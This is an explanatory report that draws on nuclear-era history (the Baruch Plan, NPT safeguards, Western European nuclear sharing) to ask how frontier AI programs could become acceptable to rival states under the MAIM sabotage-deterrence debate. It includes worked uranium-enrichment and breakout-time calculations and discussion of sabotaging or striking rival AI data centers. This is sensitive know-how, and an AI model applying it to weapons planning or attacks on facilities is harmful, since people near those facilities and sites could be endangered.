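# Nuclear-era precedents for making sensitive technology programs acceptable to rival states

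## What does it mean for rivals to accept a sensitive technology program?

Since 1945 governments have tried several ways to make a dangerous technology program acceptable to the states that fear it. In 1946 the United States offered to hand atomic energy to an international authority. Western European countries put nuclear plants under joint ownership, and most states opened their nuclear sites to international inspectors. Later Washington and Moscow worked together on a fusion reactor and a space station.

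In these cases, one state runs a program that a rival believes could threaten its security, and the rival has the means to obstruct it. The rival can withhold materials, organize trade sanctions, sabotage equipment or bomb the site. The state running the program can live with that danger, spend money on defenses, or seek an arrangement that removes the rival's fear.

### Why the question has come up for AI

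The same problem now arises with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They expected threatened states to sabotage the leading project before that happened, and called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

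In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks) could develop new weapons quickly and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. Fully automated AI research could also widen a narrow lead within months or years, so rivals would want to act early. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could act early because large data centers give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile.

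The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead disrupts a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat would work. They argue that a state has little reason to halt its program, because it loses the same thing whether it halts the program or a rival destroys it. They also warn that poor intelligence could set off a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that graduated sabotage would still slow a determined state and steer it away from the riskiest methods. They accept the danger of a premature attack but say it comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist with or without MAIM.

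*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a difficulty that seems harder to answer. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site in Bahrain, as Amazon confirmed in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). According to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), this was probably the first deliberate air attack on data centers in any conflict. The attacks are good evidence that data centers are within reach, but much weaker evidence that a state would bomb one in peacetime to stop a rival's training run, because the targets were commercial cloud facilities and a war was already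 under way.

Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to eventually rest on more than sabotage. They write that a minimal MAIM needs no treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Those forms raise a question nuclear diplomats have faced since 1946: what must a rival see, share or control before it will leave a program alone? The nuclear comparison is limited because AI is a general-purpose technology and much harder to detect than a reactor. However, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Even a nuclear arrangement that would fail for AI is worth studying to learn why it would fail.

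### Rivals, partners and degrees of acceptance

A shared program is one that several states own, finance or run together. A sanctioned program is one that an international body or agreement has approved on stated conditions. A program can be either without being the other. Iran's nuclear program after 2015, for example, was a national program that was sanctioned but not shared. Under that year's deal, Iran agreed to limit its program and admit extensive inspection, and in exchange the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift economic penalties (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

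States can also share a program without sharing its technology. Eurodif, a French enrichment plant that opened in the 1970s, had five national owners, including Iran. France ran the plant, and the other owners had a claim to part of the output but no access to the technology, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. In a black-box arrangement like this one, a state hosts, uses or partly owns equipment without learning how to build it.

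A program's partners are the states inside it, while its rivals are states that fear it and could obstruct it. A program can have many partners and still reassure no rival, a distinction that discussions of international projects often miss. Several well-known nuclear successes had only allies as partners. Those allies sometimes had their own fears, notably about West Germany, but agreement among them did not determine what Moscow would tolerate.

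Rivals can accept a program to three degrees. The fullest is participation, in which the rival joins the project and contributes people and money, and the original owner gives up some control. The second is approval, in which the rival formally agrees to the program, usually in return for limits and inspection, but may stay outside it. TheLEAST is toleration, in which the rival does not obstruct the program but need not formally agree to it.

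Toleration is the hardest of these to interpret. A state that does nothing may feel reassured, but it may also be indifferent, afraid of retaliation or busy elsewhere, and it can change its mind without breaking a promise. Approval is firmer, though governments withdraw it too. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors verified that Iran kept complying at first. An international body's approval also doesn't guarantee a rival's. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 even though it was under international inspection.

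The table places the main cases by who the rival was and where it stood.

| Program | What it was | Rival | Where the rival stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American proposal for an international atomic authority | Soviet Union | Invited inside, but refused |
| Euratom, from 1958 | Atomic energy community of six Western European states | Soviet Union | Outside |
| NATO multilateral force, 1960s | Abandoned plan for nuclear-armed ships with crews from several allies | Soviet Union | Outside |
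| URENCO, from the early 1970s | Enrichment consortium of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany | Soviet Union | Outside |
| Osirak | Iraqi research reactor | Israel | Outside |
| Iran's enrichment program | National program, under an added agreement from 2015 | Israel and the United States | Israel outside; the United States a party to the deal until 2018 |
| Fuel banks, from 2010 | Reserves of reactor fuel for states that lose their supply | States that fear new enrichment plants | Often inside, as donors or suppliers |
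| ITER, proposed in 1985 | Experimental fusion reactor | Washington and Moscow, each the other's rival | Inside |
| International Space Station | Orbiting laboratory | Russia, for the United States | Inside from 1993 |

Fuel banks fit the scheme least well, because the program that worries the rival is an enrichment plant that the customer has not yet built. Of the other cases, only the Baruch Plan, ITER and the space station bear directly on bringing a rival into a program. Euratom and URENCO are evidence of how a rival came to tolerate a program in which it had no share.

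### Enrichment and breakout

Most of the nuclear cases center on uranium enrichment. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Modern plants do this by spinning a uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges, each of which separates the slightly lighter uranium-235 a little further.

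Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer more than 90 percent. Uranium below 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at 20 percent or above is called highly enriched uranium (HEU).

The measure of the effort is the separative work unit, or SWU. A plant takes in a mass F of uranium feed and turns out a mass P of enriched product and a mass W of leftover, depleted uranium known as tails. If f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, then no uranium goes missing overall and no uranium-235 goes missing either:

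F = P + W

F·f = P·p + W·w

MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives the work in a form equivalent to this:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

V is the "value" of uranium at a given concentration. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The work is the value that comes out of the plant minus the value that goes in, with masses in kilograms.

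Suppose a state wants 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235, roughly enough for one implosion bomb. It starts from natural uranium at 0.711 percent and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. It could enrich to 90 percent in one campaign, or stop at 4.5 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and continue later.

| Step | Feed | Product | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 4.5% | 5,456 kg | 534 kg | about 3,330 SWU |
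| 4.5% to 90% | 534 kg | 25 kg | about 1,500 SWU |
| Whole route | 5,456 kg | 25 kg | about 4,820 SWU |

Enriching uranium to the level used in power stations takes about 69 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, gets a similar figure, 71 percent, for reaching 5 percent enrichment on the way to 93 percent. The later steps take less work because the first step removes nine-tenths of the material, leaving far less gas for the centrifuges to process.

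A civilian enrichment plant is also very large by the standards of a bomb program. A typical 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year according to the World Nuclear Association, or 146,000 according to Holdren. A plant that could fuel one such reactor could therefore, in theory, do the separative work for almost thirty bombs a year. If it already held 534 kg of reactor-grade material, less than 3 percent of the mass of fuel that one reactor takes in a year, it could do the last 1,500 SWU for a bomb in about four days.

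Such a dash from permitted activity to a weapon is called breakout, and the time it would take is the breakout time. Four days is a minimum. Operators would first have to rearrange centrifuges set up for low enrichment, and Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year for making the weapon once the material is ready. But a state in a hurry can enrich faster by using more uranium. If it leaves 0.711 percent uranium-235 in the tails of the second step, it needs about 590 kg of reactor-grade feed, and the enrichment work falls to about 1,150 SWU.

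Breakout time depends heavily on the enriched uranium a state already has. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to a leaked report from international inspectors that Holdren cites. Enriching all of it to 93 percent would have required only about 1,500 SWU and yielded material for 11 to 14 implosion weapons. Iran's capacity at the time was probably between 60,000 and 100,000 SWU a year. Even at the lower figure, the enrichment would have taken about nine days.

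The same capacity was too small to fuel Iran's one power reactor, at Bushehr, and Russia supplies that fuel anyway. A rival could take this as proof of a weapons program, but Holdren thinks it more likely that Iran had several motives: a weapons option, insurance against a Russian cutoff, and a first step toward fueling future reactors. The centrifuges were consistent with all three. Rivals therefore have to judge a government's intentions, which may change, and allow for having little warning if those intentions turn out to be hostile.

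Rivals also have to worry about plants they cannot see. In 1960 the American contractor Union Carbide studied the centrifuge for the US Atomic Energy Commission, in a report that the National Security Archive published in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). It concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The plant would fit in a modest-sized building and draw about four megawatts, compared with hundreds or even thousands for the older gaseous diffusion method. The study estimated that an advanced industrial country would need about five years to start producing highly enriched uranium, and that a non-industrial country would need about eight with foreign help.

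Washington wanted centrifuge designs kept secret so that they would not spread to other countries, but secrecy would also leave West Germany's neighbors knowing less about what the Germans were building. Philip Farley, who advised the Secretary of State on atomic energy, expected West Germany to resist classifying its centrifuge work because doing so could "raise suspicions" among those neighbors.

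### Safeguards and the NPT bargain

States have usually addressed this uncertainty with safeguards, which use accounting, monitoring and inspection to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Operators keep records of every batch of material. Inspectors check those records against measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Safeguards do not physically stop a diversion, so their value to a rival depends on whether they would reveal one early enough for somebody to act. This is why breakout time matters so much in these negotiations.

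The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The IAEA was established in 1957, but it held little material and mainly promoted and inspected nuclear energy. Wasil and colleagues describe its powers. Inspectors report their findings to a Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states, 13 of them chosen for their advanced nuclear technology. The Board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The Council then decides on any penalty or military action, which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto.

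Inspecting declared sites also doesn't solve the problem of secret plants. IAEA inspectors found Iran in breach of its obligations only after an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's hidden nuclear work in 2002.

Those obligations come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and all others. Four articles contain the part of the bargain that matters most here:

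- Article I: nuclear-weapon states will not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help other states to make them.
- Article II: the other members will not receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- Article III: those members accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.
- Article IV: every member keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, in conformity with Articles I and II, and members will share equipment and knowledge for that purpose.

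The superpowers did not put their own arsenals under inspection, and neither could safely remove the other's. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation that the treaty became possible only after Washington and Moscow were vulnerable to each other and both saw a gain in keeping more states from getting the bomb. In the terms used above, they approved common rules for everyone else and tolerated each other's weapons.

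Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention enrichment, and governments still disagree about whether it includes a right to enrich. Many non-nuclear members have acted as if it does. A member may build a large enrichment plant, declare it, admit inspectors and accumulate reactor-grade uranium without breaking the treaty. Article X then allows it to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

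## Why did the Soviet Union reject the Baruch Plan?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand over its bombs, plants and knowledge in stages to an international authority. The Baruch Plan, named after the American delegate Bernard Baruch, was an attempt to make nuclear technology acceptable to a rival by including the rival in the authority that controlled it. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb. Some writers now want a Baruch Plan for AI, so it matters whether the Soviet Union objected to these particular terms or would have refused any.

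The talks took place in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed on the commission in December 1945, and the General Assembly created it the next month. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. They were asked to propose ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses and remove atomic weapons from national arsenals.

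### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position, and the committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, chaired the group, and its leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory during the war. In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed the scheme that Baruch later adapted. Historians call the document the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

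The Acheson-Lilienthal Report concluded that the facts "preclude any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard" if countries kept running their own nuclear industries. Its consultants had first looked for an inspection system that would provide security, but gave up. Mines, reactors and separation plants do much the same work whether the product is electricity or a bomb, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge what its owners intended. An agency that only policed other people's work would also struggle to attract good scientists and would fall behind the field it monitored.

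The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that a prohibition resting on good faith and policing would tend to encourage secret evasion. Its most fundamental objection was that if rival countries ran plants that could produce bomb material, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give them a reason to cheat.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed transferring dangerous nuclear work from national governments to an international body. Only that body could lawfully mine uranium, so any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. Inspectors would no longer have to tell a peaceful mine from a military one.

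The scheme therefore had to distinguish "safe" from "dangerous" activities, which the consultants did in another chapter of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality, and turning that material into a weapon. They therefore classed uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives as dangerous.

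Countries and private companies could keep the rest, including radioactive tracers for medicine and industry and small research reactors. They could also run large power reactors, which the consultants considered more marginal, if the fuel was "denatured" and the reactor contained no extra uranium or thorium that could turn into new bomb material. A government that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The consultants expected the list of permitted activities to change with the science, and wanted somebody competent to keep revising it.

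The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, operate the mines and refineries, and run every plant that made bomb material. The Authority would lease denatured fuel to national operators and license their reactors. It would also do its own research, including on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a new material or method became dangerous. The report anticipated large-scale inspection only in the search for raw materials. Elsewhere, the Authority's engineers would learn what was going on by working alongside national ones.

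A government could still seize internationally owned plants on its soil. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance", so that no country would have all the facilities if the arrangement collapsed. A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. The consultants thought a government that seized a plant would need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat, although Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months. The scheme thus relied on breakout time, as later nuclear agreements would. But achieving a balance meant building plants capable of producing bomb material in countries that had none.

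The weakest part of the design was the denatured fuel. Denaturing meant mixing the fuel with another isotope of the same element, which chemical processing could not remove, so that the mixture would run a reactor but not explode. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with a large effort, and that future discoveries might make denatured material usable in bombs. They still relied on denaturing to justify leaving power reactors in national hands.

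Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb program. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these negotiations, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that the consultants had gambled on a speculative technical fix that never worked out. Something similar does exist for uranium, since low-enriched fuel is uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238. But centrifuges can undo the dilution, and most of the work of reaching weapons grade has already gone into making the fuel. Much of what the consultants called safe was therefore less safe than they believed, and a faithful version of their plan would have needed more inspection or a larger international monopoly.

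### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he obtained the power to shape the policy himself. The plan he presented to the Commission on 14 June 1946 kept the report's international authority but was tougher on violators and friendlier to private business.

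Baruch's best-known change was to add punishment, which the consultants had left out as a political matter. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which Zaidi and Dafoe note could have included atomic attack. He also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment. The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the UN, and Washington had wanted the veto too, partly because Congress would never have let other countries send American troops to war.

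Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all thought the clause removing the veto was pointless. They argued, in varying forms, that the only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and the other powers could go to war whether or not the Council had voted. The clause gave the United States little extra security, but it mattered more to the Soviet Union, at least politically, because nine of the other eleven members of the Commission usually leaned toward Washington and the veto was Moscow's one sure protection against being outvoted.

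Baruch also reduced the Authority's role. The consultants had wanted it to mine and refine all uranium itself. Baruch's advisers included bankers and a mining engineer, and mining companies lobbied him against public ownership. His plan left mining and refining to private industry under various forms of international control. The Authority would own or manage only activities "potentially dangerous to world security".

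Zaidi and Dafoe also list a survey of Soviet resources among the central elements of Baruch's plan. It was to be the first step, with no equivalent disclosure by the United States at that point. Baruch insisted on the survey, but the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had already made gaining knowledge and control of raw materials the Authority's first major task. This complicates the common view that Baruch spoiled a fair plan, because the part that put the Soviet Union at the greatest disadvantage was in the plan before he received it.

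### The order of concessions

No treaty could hand over every plant, bomb and secret on a single day, so one side had to go first. The consultants had initially said little about the transition because they thought diplomats should negotiate the order, but Acheson's committee made them add a section on it. Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime science chief, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army. He argued that if the United States gave up its bombs at once, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power.

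The section the consultants added sets only the first steps and leaves the rest to negotiation. *A forerunner of the NPT?* (Goldschmidt, 1986), by a scientific adviser to the French delegation, gives the order in which the United States would then have handed things over. The table combines the two sources. The later entries in the Soviet column follow from the rule that no country could do dangerous work on its own account.

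| Stage | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on a charter | Some secret theory, mostly about peaceful uses | Nothing yet |
| Survey and control of raw materials | Its knowledge of uranium ores, and control of its own supplies | The secrecy of its deposits, control of its ore, and its ban on foreign surveyors |
| Transfer of plants | The production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, with the skills to run them | Its right to run such plants itself |
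| Transfer of bomb material | Its stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium | Any stocks it had made |
| End of weapons work | The Los Alamos laboratory and the finished bombs | Little more, since its own program would already have lost its uranium |

The two sides' positions differ most in the second row. A Soviet government that complied would have opened its territory and lost the uranium for its bomb program. At that point the United States would still have had its bombs and the plants to make more, and the plan did not require it to stop making them. American negotiators never said at what stage production would end. They promised only to dispose of the bombs once effective safeguards were in place.

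The United States would give up little in the early stages, so it could abandon the process partway through without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Soviet officials could also read, tried to reassure Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic ...".

Wallace publicly criticized the arrangement in September 1946, comparing it to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. He objected that the United States was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to continue the game.

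The Americans were also taking a risk, because they could not take back information once they had disclosed it. The consultants accepted that early American disclosures might help a country acting in bad faith, conceivably saving it a year or so. But these disclosures were worth less to Moscow than they appeared, because Soviet spies had already obtained secrets from Los Alamos. Soviet disclosures would have been just as permanent, and American intelligence had no comparable source inside the Soviet program.

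### Gromyko's counterproposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June 1946 with a plan that reversed the sequence of the American one. Countries would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, then destroy their existing weapons within three months of its taking effect. Within six months, each government would pass laws punishing violations on its own territory as crimes against humanity. Two committees would study the exchange of scientific information and ways of enforcing the ban, and the Security Council veto would remain.

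Only the United States had bombs to destroy. Goldschmidt considers Gromyko's proposal to have amounted to unilateral American disarmament with nothing in return, since each government would police itself. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. With Soviet divisions in central Europe and the American army shrinking, it is hard to imagine any president accepting Gromyko's terms. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt Moscow expected an American president to accept them.

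The American arsenal was smaller than most people thought. The United States had about seven atomic bombs in January 1946, but secrecy was so tight that military planners that month assumed it had 196. Goldschmidt argues that with so few bombs, the United States could not have hidden a significant number of them, so inspectors could have checked American disarmament far more reliably in 1946 than they ever could later.

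The Commission spent the autumn looking for compromises on the stages, the veto and the extent of international management. Baruch then forced a vote, with Truman's support. By late December, the Soviet delegate was declining to discuss the draft text (United Nations, 1946). On 30 December the Commission adopted its report, based on the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

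The Commission held this vote, as the historian David Holloway makes clear in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, though Zaidi and Dafoe in one passage place it in the Security Council. The difference matters because an abstention in the Commission did not block the report. It went on to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947.

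### The case that the terms were unfair

The simplest explanation for the Soviet refusal is that the plan was a bad offer for Moscow. The order of concessions favored the United States, and the plan would have limited the veto, a right the Soviet Union had insisted on only a year earlier. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, that Oppenheimer came to regard the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and that the Soviets had shown cautious interest in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report before they rejected Baruch's version.

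American conduct outside the Commission supports this reading. In July 1946 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, a partner in the wartime program. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. They describe Baruch and his team as unwilling to support any deal that required substantial American compromise.

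However, much of what Moscow rejected came from the original report. In 1947 Gromyko called international ownership and management of nuclear plants "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", but this was the consultants' central idea, and Baruch had scaled it back. The Soviet position also softened little after Baruch resigned, right after the December vote. The majority on the Commission dropped one of the more extreme claims on national property by agreeing that uranium still in the ground would belong to the country where it lay, but the Soviet and Polish delegates still refused the plan.

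The veto may have mattered less than the public argument over it suggested. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed letting the control body make decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans did not explore how far that offer went. The offer suggests that a compromise on voting was possible, though accepting majority votes on routine inspections is very different from accepting them on whether to punish a great power.

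If unfair terms were the main cause of the Soviet rejection, a much fairer offer than the Acheson-Lilienthal Report should have had a real chance. At a minimum, that offer would have had to commit the United States to stop making bombs when the Soviet Union opened its territory, and let countries keep their own plants. Neither the consultants nor Baruch proposed that, so nobody can be certain how Moscow would have answered.

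### Stalin's decision to build a bomb

Another explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He ordered a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and the work continued throughout the talks. The first Soviet reactor started up on 24 December 1946, six days before the Commission voted.

Holloway examined cables from the last three months of 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which show how and why the Soviet position on inspection changed. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Lavrenti Beria, another senior Soviet leader, complaining that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and looked as if it opposed verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next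 day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly.

The Americans replied that Molotov's own proposals did not mention control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later. His only comment was that inspection of general arms reductions should be separate, because it would be temporary while atomic inspection would be permanent.

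Holloway doubts that the exchange shows Stalin was open to inspection. He thinks the two men paid close attention to their position at the UN but did not necessarily believe agreement was possible, or even want it. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticize the American plan while offering a coherent alternative. The timing fits that view, since each Soviet move toward inspection followed a warning that the existing position looked bad.

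Forty years later, in a remark Holloway quotes, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have continued building a Soviet bomb whatever happened at the UN. He added that Stalin knew Truman would keep the American ones. Gromyko had run the Soviet side of the talks and was in a good position to judge, but he was speaking from memory and may not have known what Stalin would have done with a better offer. The cables do not settle the question, as they contain no discussion of what terms Stalin might have accepted. The Soviet bomb program does not settle it either, since a government can start a weapons program partly to have something to trade.

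The evidence that Stalin was unlikely to agree to any form of international control is stronger than the evidence that the plan's terms alone were to blame. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians broadly hold this view of Stalin, but warn that historians know less about Soviet policy than American policy. Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race and believed he could catch up. He also opposed admitting foreign missions to the Soviet Union.

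Some Americans overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to catch up. Bush and his colleague James Conant estimated that a Soviet bomb was three or four years away, which proved about right, but Groves thought twenty years was more likely. A government that expects its monopoly to last another twenty years has little reason to make large concessions to end it.

If this explanation is right, better terms would not have persuaded Stalin to renounce the bomb in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. A fair offer could still have been worth making, because Moscow would have found it harder to defend a refusal in public.

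### Inspection and exposure to attack

Inspection would have been a problem even if both governments had wanted a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describe the problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. The United States needed enough access to be confident that the Soviet Union was not building bombs in secret. But it could have used the same access to choose targets for its own bombs. An agreement was possible only if Moscow could safely allow enough access to reassure Washington.

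In 1946 there was probably no level of inspection that both sides would have accepted. Goldschmidt writes that the Soviet Union relied on the secrecy of its military and industrial sites as protection against an American atomic attack. It had no bombs with which to retaliate, so secrecy provided some of the security that a nuclear arsenal would provide later. A 1946 paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the State Department's published records, found no realistic system of inspection and control yet apparent that would ensure against secret bomb production. If American planners doubted that even full access would be enough, they were unlikely to accept less.

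The best test of this explanation came on 11 June 1947, when Gromyko presented a detailed Soviet inspection plan. Countries would keep their own mines and plants. An International Control Commission with its own inspectors would visit them periodically, check their accounts, weigh and analyze their materials, and investigate suspected violations. It would report to governments and the Security Council, and could recommend action against violators. Gromyko ruled out permanent inspectors, arguing that continuous inspection would turn into management.

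This was much more than he had offered a year earlier. Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris the next day that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. In 1986, he noted that the scheme closely resembled the safeguards that most of the world later accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It went further in one respect by covering uranium mines, which the later system exempted.

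The plan still had two gaps that mattered to Washington. Periodic visits to declared plants would do little to find secret ones, though the clause on suspected violations might have helped. The ban on atomic weapons would also have to be in force before governments concluded the inspection treaty, so the United States would have had to give up its bombs before knowing whether inspections would follow.

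On 5 April 1948 the Commission rejected the 1947 proposals by nine votes to two. Goldschmidt had helped to write the argument against them, which was that it was "completely unrealistic" to expect a country to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that all others would be prevented from making them. He observed that by 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had done roughly that by joining the treaty. The comparison is a little unfair to his earlier argument, because those countries had no nuclear weapons to give up and many had a nuclear-armed ally, whereas the proposals asked the United States to dismantle an arsenal it already relied on.

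Goldschmidt suspected that the Soviet leaders might have felt free to offer inspection because they were sure the West would refuse. They were similarly guarded about the majority's plan for the international agency to set quotas on how much uranium each country mined and how much nuclear material and energy it produced. The *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (November 1948), from Stalin's files, instructed the Soviet delegation not to refuse to discuss quotas, but to remember that discussing them did not mean accepting them. According to the Wilson Center's summary, the Soviets considered quotas useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

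The Soviet proposals of 1946 and 1947 each put a ban on weapons first. That order fits both the view that Stalin was protecting his bomb program and the view that he could not risk inspection while only the United States had bombs. If he wanted the bomb for its own sake, no treaty terms would have changed his mind, but if the obstacle was exposure to attack, it could ease once the balance of power or the means of inspection changed. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a bargain would have been easier had the two sides been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. Summerscales describes how satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling later let each side watch the other from a distance, which eased the deadlock over inspectors on the ground.

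Better drafting could not have done either of those things in 1946, but a less ambitious agreement might have needed less of both. Goldschmidt does not believe that either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948, but he wonders whether serious talks on the Soviet inspection plan could have led, before the hydrogen bomb arrived, to a treaty limiting nuclear weapons to two countries, with a small number each. This is the most plausible of the missed opportunities, because it would not have required Stalin to stop building a bomb. But he would have had to accept inspectors while American bombs still existed, and his government's 1947 plan had insisted that the ban come first. The Commission rejected that plan less than a year and a half before the first Soviet test.

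## Which forms of nuclear sharing in Western Europe did the Soviet Union accept?

About ten years after the Baruch Plan failed, Western European governments began to share nuclear technology with one another and with the United States. The Soviet Union had no part in these arrangements and judged them mainly by whether they would bring West Germany closer to a nuclear weapon. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and from 1955 West Germany was rearming as a member of NATO.

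Soviet diplomats had to respond to three forms of nuclear sharing. Euratom, founded in 1957, put the civilian nuclear industries of six countries under common controls. The Multilateral Force, which the United States proposed in 1960, would have given NATO members a jointly owned fleet armed with nuclear missiles. The United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries, including West Germany, under American guard.

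The Soviet Union tolerated the American nuclear weapons stationed in Western Europe, but it opposed the proposed NATO missile fleet until Washington abandoned the plan. It protested against Euratom at first and accepted it in 1968, once the IAEA was to check Euratom's safeguards. Most of the bargaining took place between 1966 and 1968, during the negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

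### Euratom's controls and the French exception

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany began planning a European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1955. They were short of fuel and wanted a nuclear industry that could compete with the American and British ones. They also wanted to keep West German nuclear work peaceful, according to *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001). In January 1956 the French official Jean Monnet proposed that Euratom own all fissile material and use it only for peaceful purposes. Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, supported him and renounced a French bomb.

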